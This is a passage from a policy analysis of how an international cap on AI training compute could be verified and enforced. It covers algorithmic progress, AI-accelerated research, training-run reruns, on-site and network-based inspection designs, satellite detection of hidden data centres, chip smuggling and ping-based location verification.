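Methods sometimes improve in jumps rather than at a steady threefold a year. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could let 16 unmonitored chips do the work of 115. Steady progress would give governments time to notice that a treaty was weakening and to lower its limits, but a jump might come with little warning.

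An approach other than deep learning (training large neural networks on data) might need far less compute from the start. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded. It is hard to say how likely this is, and a long halt would give people more time to find such an approach.

Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute for inference, letting the model work through a problem at length before answering or produce many attempts and select the best. OpenAI's o-series models made this approach prominent, and MIRI's researchers see it as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on large training runs. A cap on training FLOP does not limit inference compute, so a developer could stay under the cap and still get better answers by running the model on more chips.

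A developer pays for training once but pays for longer thinking during inference with every answer, so a limit on the speed or size of clusters would restrict such thinking. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart anticipated that future agreements might have to cover inference and training after a model's main run. They considered this difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. One option is to prevent the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre, but this can't work for models that people have already downloaded. They also expected advances in distributed training to let many smaller sites act as one, which would weaken any limit based on the size of a single site.

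### AI systems that do AI research

The threefold rate comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do some of it and may be speeding it up considerably.

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

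The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies. Many of the tasks had clear right answers, unlike much real research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

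*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. But in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. The statements don't necessarily conflict, because AI might contribute a great deal to each model without making the company's overall progress any faster. Still, they make it harder to attribute Argon's high score to extra compute.

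Faster research would be a serious problem for a compute cap. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and a hundredfold fall would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2. The effect at Anthropic could be even larger, because if the pace of its overall progress doubled while its compute kept growing at the same rate, its methods must have improved at more than twice their earlier pace.

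A cap on training could add to this effect, because a company that could no longer use its chips for a huge training run could use them to run more AI researchers. These are finished models, so running them counts as inference. How much this would achieve depends on whether small experiments are enough to find better methods. If the important discoveries only show up in very large training runs, a cap would hold back AI researchers as well as human ones. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but it studied a company free to run experiments as large as it could afford. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's work that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation doesn't apply directly to a world with a cap.

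Scher and colleagues wanted a halt to begin before AI could automate much of its own development. Once it can, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures than those in the proposed treaty. If METR is right, little time remains to adopt the treaty in its present form.

### A ban on some AI research

MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms as well, since they would let AI progress continue under a limit on compute alone. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they present it as necessary to prevent superintelligence.

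The ban would cover research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. It might later extend to approaches other than deep learning. Work on specific applications would remain legal. The plan cites as precedents the restrictions on research into nuclear and chemical weapons, and American limits on publishing nuclear research.

To check compliance, governments would gather intelligence, interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors would also examine training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty allows with approval. Developers could use only approved methods in these runs, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

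Checking training runs is the most practical part of the research ban, because inspectors would already be monitoring the hardware. But these checks would miss theoretical work and any experiment below 10^22 FLOP. To find those, governments would have to watch what people work on and whom they talk to, which threatens liberty far more directly than counting chips. Banning research also loses much of the advantage of governing AI through hardware, because a researcher can explain a better training method to someone else in an afternoon.

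The estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers may also be out of date, because it assumes that people do the research. If AI systems can do a large share of it, a person with modest skills and access to a strong model could contribute, and governments would have to monitor how people use these models as well as what known experts do.

Despite these problems, even an incomplete research ban could help. If it slowed the improvement in methods from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would take 11 years instead of about four. Governments might achieve some of this slowdown by closing the relevant company laboratories and stopping open publication, since researchers build on one another's results. But the remaining progress would happen in secret, so inspectors would know less about how capable a model trained below the cap could be.

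Governments could instead leave research alone and lower the cap every year. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in just over four years. After that, it would increasingly apply to ordinary people and their computers. A falling cap would therefore only postpone the choice between intrusive monitoring and giving up the limit.

Whether a cap needs a research ban alongside it depends largely on how long it has to delay dangerous AI. Amodei thinks another year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a low cap might last long enough without a ban, provided enough countries joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably give a couple of years before someone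 else did.

They want to be able to maintain a halt for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Over the 20 years that Miotti and colleagues want, a threefold yearly improvement compounds to a factor of about 3.5 billion. If the trend could somehow continue for that long, a single H100 at full speed could do the equivalent of today's 10^27 FLOP training run in about five minutes.

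## How could inspectors check what declared chips are doing?

Counting chips shows how much computation an owner could perform, but a cap limits what the owner does with the chips. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one training a permitted model, because the two may differ only in their code and data. Inspectors therefore need evidence about the computations, which the owner will want to provide without revealing the model's weights, because a rival could copy them.

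Inspections that create a high risk of discovery may be enough to deter cheating, even if they don't make it impossible, because a government or company that breaks an agreement usually wants to appear to be keeping it.

### Rerunning part of the training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that later designs still draw on. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It has five steps:

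1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy. The firmware also calculates a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals, known as checkpoints. Inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
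3. Inspectors regularly examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location. They confirm each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to supply a matching transcript. Inspectors pick a few stretches between checkpoints, repeat the training for those stretches, and see whether they arrive close to the next checkpoint.
5. If the transcript holds up, inspectors compare it with the rules, which might limit the total FLOP, the kind of training data or the model's score on a test.

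The reruns work because a model's weights at any point follow almost entirely from its starting weights, data and settings. A false account of the training should therefore lead to different weights. Inspectors repeat only small parts because a full rerun would take as much computing as the original. They look for a close rather than exact match because tiny differences in how hardware calculates build up even between two honest runs. Owners would also have to start each run from random weights generated by an agreed formula, so that inspectors can confirm that a transcript goes back to the start of training.

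The reruns take place on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to outside networks. The owner loads the real transcript there. Software confirms that the transcript matches the earlier hashes, reruns the chosen stretches and reports whether they passed, without showing inspectors the data or the weights.

Shavit presented this as a design with open problems, the largest of which is verifying that a transcript is genuine. Researchers first developed these reruns to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and nobody had proved them secure even for that purpose. A treaty would need a stronger version, because a government might be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original training had cost.

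### How many checks are enough?

Suppose an owner declares a million small pieces of work, and 1% of the declarations are false. A single random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that n checks all miss is 0.99^n, so the chance of catching at least one false declaration is 1 − 0.99^n. After 100 checks it is 63%, and after 300 it is 95%. Smaller amounts of cheating take more checks to find:

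| Random checks | 1% of declarations false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of declarations. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) that inspectors therefore need no more checks to rule out a given percentage of cheating at a huge data centre than at a small one.

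However, the same percentage means more compute at a larger site. One per cent of a cluster of 100,000 H100s is 1,000 H100s, which could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's treaty in about a month. To be 95% sure that false declarations cover no more than 16 H100s' worth of work, inspectors at that site would need to make nearly 19,000 checks and find no failures. That is too many for human inspectors to do themselves, though software could do it.

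The formula also assumes that checking a false declaration always reveals that it is false, and that the declarations cover everything the chips did. Inspectors need separate evidence for the second assumption, such as measurements of how heavily the chips were used.

Similar reasoning shows how many chips inspectors would have to examine in Shavit's scheme. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and an owner of 100,000 H100s continues a training run to twice that. Only snapshots from the second half prove a breach, because the owner could have stopped legally before then. Completing the second half in 30 days would take about 3,900 chips running at peak speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved at least one in that time. A chip chosen at random from the 100,000 therefore has a 3.7% chance of holding proof, and inspecting 62 chips a month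 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to examine about 630 chips a month for the same chance.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could do this for the whole world, assuming a limit of 10^25 FLOP, 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI has since counted about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed. If each chip were as fast as in Shavit's estimate, checking them would take about 470 inspectors, or about 4,700 with MIRI's limit.

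### Inside the chip or beside it

Shavit's scheme relies on the owner's chips to record their own activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts to compare that approach with five others. It calls the six approaches layers because each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the others would serve as backups if one failed.

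| Layer | Evidence | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data that each chip used | Early versions exist, but probably can't withstand a capable state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis |
| Physical sensors | Power draw, temperature and similar measurements | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis |
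| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to inspectors | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Findings from spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Already exists |

In all six layers, owners would first declare which large clusters they have and how they use them. Inspectors would then check that the declarations are true, that the declared work is legal, and that known clusters do no undeclared work. They would also have to look for hidden clusters, which is a separate problem. In the technical layers, software would examine the confidential data and give inspectors little more than a verdict.

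Features inside the chip offer the fullest view because they have direct access to its code and data. But inspectors can't simply trust what the chips report, because the owner has unlimited physical access to them and, in the hardest case, the owner's government also controls the company that designed them. The owner, in turn, worries that a device supplied by a foreign government might copy the model or sabotage the cluster.

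Inspectors could take a device apart and still miss a harmful function. Cankaya cites research showing that a manufacturer could hide one in a chip so well that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Existing AI chips are poorly secured because designers tend to put speed first, and hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

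Devices outside the chip avoid the worst of these difficulties. They can be simple, and engineers can add them to chips already in use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that a focused effort could produce and install such devices in as little as several months. New functions inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute.

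Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about the strongest network taps, which would record everything that passes between chips. These taps require changes to proprietary parts beside the processor, and full coverage could take millions of devices. Physical sensors are easier to add but less precise, because inspectors have to use signs such as power draw to infer how much a chip computed.

The technical layers also don't cover every limit in MIRI's treaty. Baker and colleagues consider only computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips running for months. The treaty's training cap of 10^24 FLOP is at the edge of that range, and its limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored cluster is far below it.

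### Checking a model without seeing it

In privacy-preserving verification, an owner runs an agreed program on secret data, and the inspectors receive the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. For example, they might learn that a model's training used less than 10^24 FLOP without seeing its weights. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts this with human inspection. Human inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can examine a program in advance to confirm that it releases only the agreed result.

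Inspectors also have information to keep secret. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and an owner who saw the questions could train the model to pass. Privacy-preserving methods can hide the test from the owner and the model from the inspectors.

One method that already works is confidential computing, a hardware feature that protects data while a chip processes them and can certify which program ran. Nvidia includes it in its Hopper and Blackwell chips. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such technology by inspecting code and then running it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks the approach is probably good enough for commercial models and could be used widely now. But its designers didn't build it to resist the United States or China, so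 Harack would not rely on it to protect state secrets.

Harack and colleagues propose that rival governments jointly build, guard and inspect a neutral data centre. A data centre under inspection would work normally while producing hashes of its code and data. Its owner would later send the encrypted originals to the neutral site, where software would confirm that they match the hashes and test them against the rules. Only the results would leave the site, so neither government would see the other's data.

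The hashes could come from confidential computing in the owner's chips or from new devices in the owner's network. Using both would give inspectors two independent sources of evidence. Either way, both governments would have to inspect the hardware before monitoring it continuously. The neutral data centre doesn't exist, and neither do network devices of the kind required.

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short brief, is more optimistic, listing the amount of compute and its split between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify today or in the near future. These facts are coarser than those Harack and colleagues want to check. Their report also deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including rapid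 algorithmic progress and a treaty that covers even secret military uses of AI. A more modest agreement on commercial data centres could probably start earlier.

### A sealed room in the data centre

Cankaya's working draft, written at MIRI, describes a system that keeps the owner's secrets on site and doesn't need a chip that both sides trust.

Network taps would copy all the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers, and send only hashes out of the building. The owner would store the data, or whatever is needed to reproduce it, along with a list of what each part was for. At any later time, inspectors could choose some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The owner would send that data into a sealed room in the same data centre.

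The room would hold at least three separate computer systems, including one the owner trusts, one the inspectors trust and one from a third party. Each system would confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the computation and check whether it was legal. The result would go to both sides only if all the systems agreed. Otherwise, nothing would leave the room and an investigation would begin.

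The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones. An optical splitter, for example, is made of fused glass fibres and sends identical copies of a signal to both sides. It contains no electronics, so either side can examine it under a microscope. The owner can use its copy to confirm that a tap sends out only correct hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a tap, in which processors from the two sides check each other's work.

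Much of the technology is already in use. Stock exchanges record their network traffic, and telephone companies tap theirs for the police. Cankaya therefore hopes that governments could install the system within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. But nobody has built the complete system, and engineers still have to develop suitable taps, affordable enclosures that stop data from bypassing them, and the sealed room.

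The system suits inference better than training, because training chips exchange so much data that the monitored group might have to include the whole cluster to keep that traffic behind the taps. A commenter on the online version, *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. This is awkward for a cap on training, but checking inference would still help, because a data centre that can show its chips spent nearly all their time answering users can also show that they had little time left to train anything.

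Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method, could eventually replace the sealed room. They let someone show that a computation is correct without revealing the secret data in it. Such proofs are slow to produce. In one experiment Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 chip needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. But inspectors need proofs for only a small random sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips producing proofs for a day could show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of the requests handled by a fleet of 200,000 chips broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance.

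### Resident inspectors, cameras and meters

Inspectors could use simpler methods much sooner. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that work adds checking for tampering and auditing the site's security to the list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

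Inspectors can use cameras and seals to monitor a site between visits, as the IAEA does at the nuclear facilities it inspects. According to Uppsala University (2026), international inspection bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly. A camera can show that the chips are still in their racks, but not what they are computing.

Inspectors could learn a little more from power meters by comparing the electricity a cluster uses with what its declared work should need, and asking about any large difference. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably distinguish training from inference if a government were trying to disguise one as the other. They see more promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but have only a slow link to the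 outside, which is enough for users' text but not for a larger training run. Inspectors could check this arrangement without seeing any code.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies with broad access, and argues that this could verify a slowdown without new technology. Countries have often accepted inspectors from a rival. According to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification arrangements in two-party arms-control agreements. But inspectors with broad access to a laboratory would learn some of its most valuable secrets, which the more complicated designs try to prevent. Escorts, which nuclear inspections have long used, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

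Inspectors could also learn a lot from employees. Baker and colleagues report that OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its Gemini models. The more people who know about a forbidden project, the harder it is to keep secret. But this protection weakens as AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people are needed.

A treaty that took effect next year would have to rely mainly on these methods. They give good evidence of how many chips a site has and fair evidence of how heavily the chips are used. To learn which model the chips are training, inspectors would need either the technical systems that are still in development or much deeper access than most owners would want to give.

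### Checks by cloud companies

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit in which a cloud company links its chip allocation records and its billing or usage data to each customer's unique identifier. An auditor could then calculate how much computation a customer did over a period, which is relevant to a limit on training, and how much computing power the customer had at any one moment, which is relevant to a limit on rented capacity.

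One customer may rent from several companies, so the paper recommends a system for those companies to share information. It cites a legal arrangement that lets American financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering.

These audits are proposed conditions that BIS might place on foreign cloud companies that buy American chips. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, the need for a licence can already depend on whether customers are based in China. In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

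Identity checks are less intrusive than inspecting computations, but they show only who rented the chips, not what the customer did with them. They also don't help with developers that own their data centres and so have no outside provider to check them.

### What remains unsolved

Several problems affect more than one of these designs. Shavit suggests owners could commit to their training data before a run begins, which would make a transcript harder to fake. But in reinforcement learning, some of the data come from the model's own attempts during training, so the owner can't list them in advance. AI chips also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and Shavit found no simple way to distinguish these from AI training. Until researchers find one, some chips would need an exemption.

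Rules about how people use a model are harder to check than rules about its size. A program can add up FLOP or confirm that a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation was part of a forbidden project takes judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI agents in the sealed room could make that judgement, though researchers would first have to show that the agents are reliable and hard to manipulate.

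Inspectors would also have to deal with false alarms. If technical faults made one check in a thousand fail, a round of 19,000 checks would produce about 19 alarms at a site where nobody had cheated. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing them all would remove the deterrent. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and perhaps a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system before using it, so that they know which faults are common. Cankaya also wants them to agree in advance on a procedure that ends with a clear finding of either error or cheating, though nobody has yet worked out such a procedure for AI.

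## Can chips and data centres outside the system be found?

Inspectors can check a data centre only if they know it exists. A government could pass every inspection of its declared chips while training a forbidden model on others. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore divide enforcing a compute cap into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that inspectors will fail at the third first, because better training methods keep reducing the size of the cluster needed to train a forbidden model.

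### Why hidden chips are the hardest problem

Supervising known chips doesn't become much harder as clusters shrink. Inspectors monitor each chip individually, so a lower limit adds sites and costs but no new kind of task. If they can't tell what a site is doing, they can cut its power as a last resort, which works on a cluster of any size.

Tracking new chips also looks manageable in theory. Inspectors would follow every AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored building. Governments would normally refuse permission to move chips anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. Building a secret factory isn't feasible at present because chip factories are so large and complex. Simpler chips might become good enough one day, but the factory making them would still be easier to find than the small clusters it supplied.

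Inspectors don't know where to look for hidden chips or how many there are. But they might have to search only once. If every chip made after a treaty began went to a monitored site, the hidden stock could only shrink, as chips failed or became obsolete. This assumes that the tracking of new chips works almost perfectly, because if even a few kept escaping it, inspectors would have to keep searching.

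Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements and found that they concentrate on supervising known chips. The other two problems get less attention, although supervision is of little use if a country can hide a second stock of chips.

### What records and satellites can find

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has located facilities that hold about 3 million of them, or 15%. Its researchers used company documents, building permits and satellite images, and looked only for sites large enough to confirm from public sources. A government that could demand records and question employees would probably find many more.

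Sales records can account for more chips than photographs can. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips, or 78% of the total, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

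That figure sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A single site with a million H100s would need about 1,000 megawatts, so it would be hard to hide. The same chips spread across a thousand buildings would be much harder to find, and knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in.

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove it. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is a useful clue. Smaller data centres use the same kinds of cooling equipment as ordinary businesses. The table also shows how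 long a site of each size would take to reach two of the proposed caps, assuming 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 80 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Common air-conditioning units | 10 months | 800 years |

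Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, so even a steady 10-megawatt load doesn't prove that a site is doing AI work. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to visit. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary American businesses use a similar amount of power.

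Aircraft can photograph a building in more detail than satellites, but they need permission to fly over it. Vibration sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, though only from nearby. Informants are valuable at sites of any size, but smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk.

Satellites are much better suited to enforcing a loose cap than a strict one. A site just small enough to escape notice in satellite images would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only three days to pass MIRI's limit of 10^24. Even the loose cap would become harder to enforce as training methods improved.

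All of this describes sites that nobody is trying to hide. Concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't confidently rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### How firm is the 10-megawatt line?

The 10-megawatt line rests on a single study, for which Joshua Clymer (2025) built a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that gap. If it is near the lower end, satellites could find sites with little more than 3,000 H100-equivalents.

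Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. Their paper doesn't cover consumer graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, all of which could make enforcement harder. It also doesn't address what should happen after a discovery, which matters a great deal for deterrence.

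Both researchers work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for action against threats to humanity's survival. Supporters of an AI treaty have little reason to exaggerate how easily someone could evade one, so their pessimism about hidden chips is fairly credible. Their confidence about the other two problems deserves more caution, because for both they describe a complete system of controls and treat it as technically sufficient without testing whether governments and companies would make it work.

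### What smuggling shows about tracking new chips

American export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips out of China, provide such a test. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips still reach China and other unauthorised places, though nobody knows how many.

The known cases vary greatly in size. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s, and the Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in less than a day if one owner had them all. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that shipments range from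 a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time, usually through a company in a third country that imported them legally.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. The plan for tracking new chips relies heavily on TSMC being easy to monitor. If the allegation is true, Huawei deceived the most important manufacturer in the supply chain, so concentrated manufacturing makes tracking possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it well.

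Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Huang's defence is that Nvidia didn't know. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company.

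Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. American prosecutors are investigating whether it was involved in smuggling Nvidia products to China, and the company denies wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

American officials have also hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI servers that seemed likely to be diverted, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which cites Reuters. The trackers can help build a case against a particular smuggler, but officials have to pick the right shipment in advance. Location verification would instead let regulators check chips routinely, long after the sale.

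### How a chip can show where it is

Satellite navigation doesn't work well for locating chips, because the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and an owner could fake them. Most proposals instead use the time a message takes to reach the chip and return.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that this particular chip answered. The landmark times the round trip to work out how far away the chip could be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, and the chip is within 500 kilometres. A cautious regulator might allow for faster routes through the air, where light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would raise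 the limit to 750 kilometres.

Slow equipment and indirect cables can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a regulator can send many pings and use the fastest reply. Several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, where there is a landmark. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply by fibre from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, and a 5-millisecond reply would rule it out. The method works less well near a border. If the landmark were in Hanoi, a 5-millisecond reply could come from up to 500 kilometres away, a range that includes the Chinese city of Nanning. Hanoi is under 150 kilometres from China, so only a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds would show that the chip was outside China.

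The pings are designed to show regulators a chip's rough location without revealing its data. This makes them less intrusive but also less useful. A chip in Malaysia can respond correctly to every ping while a Chinese company rents it over the internet, a gap that the BIS rule of November 2026 addresses. The pings also don't show whether a chip is training a forbidden model.

A chip's failure to respond is harder to interpret. A thief may have disconnected the chip, it may have broken down, or its owner may be keeping it offline for security. The system also depends on the key inside each chip staying secret, because someone who copied the key could respond in the chip's place from another location. A capable state could probably do that, so the method is better suited to catching commercial smugglers.

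### What would it cost, and what would it catch?

CSET compared methods of locating chips by whether regulators could verify the results and by how accurate, secure and easy to repeat each method was. Pings and physical inspections did best, ahead of other electronic methods, company inventories, video inspections and schemes in which owners mail chips in. CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up suspicious results in person. Pings cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows, but an inspector can find out why a chip has stopped responding.

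CSET concludes that the location verification system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But CSET also says that location verification has significant shortcomings, which limit its net value and have received too little attention. Most supporters of the method endorse it with fewer reservations.

Earlier cost estimates were low. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put the cost of setting up a software-only system and running it for several years at less than $1 million. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate that covering the world's major data centres would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The two estimates are consistent only if the smaller one assumes far fewer landmarks or the use of existing servers. A demonstration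 with H100s used servers rented from Google, which suggests that a regulator might not need to buy many.

The pings themselves are cheap, since even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s. Following up the results could cost much more. If the system covered all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count and one in a thousand failed to answer for innocent reasons, investigators would have about 20,000 false alarms to sort through. They could dismiss many by sending another ping or calling the owner, but BIS has few people for this work.

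Responsibility for a chip can also become unclear as it changes hands. CSET wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and to report any that turn up elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company that ran the system alone would have to report evidence against its own customers.

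Regulators don't yet have large-scale experience with such a system. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods for a period before BIS decides whether to require one.

### The Chip Security Act

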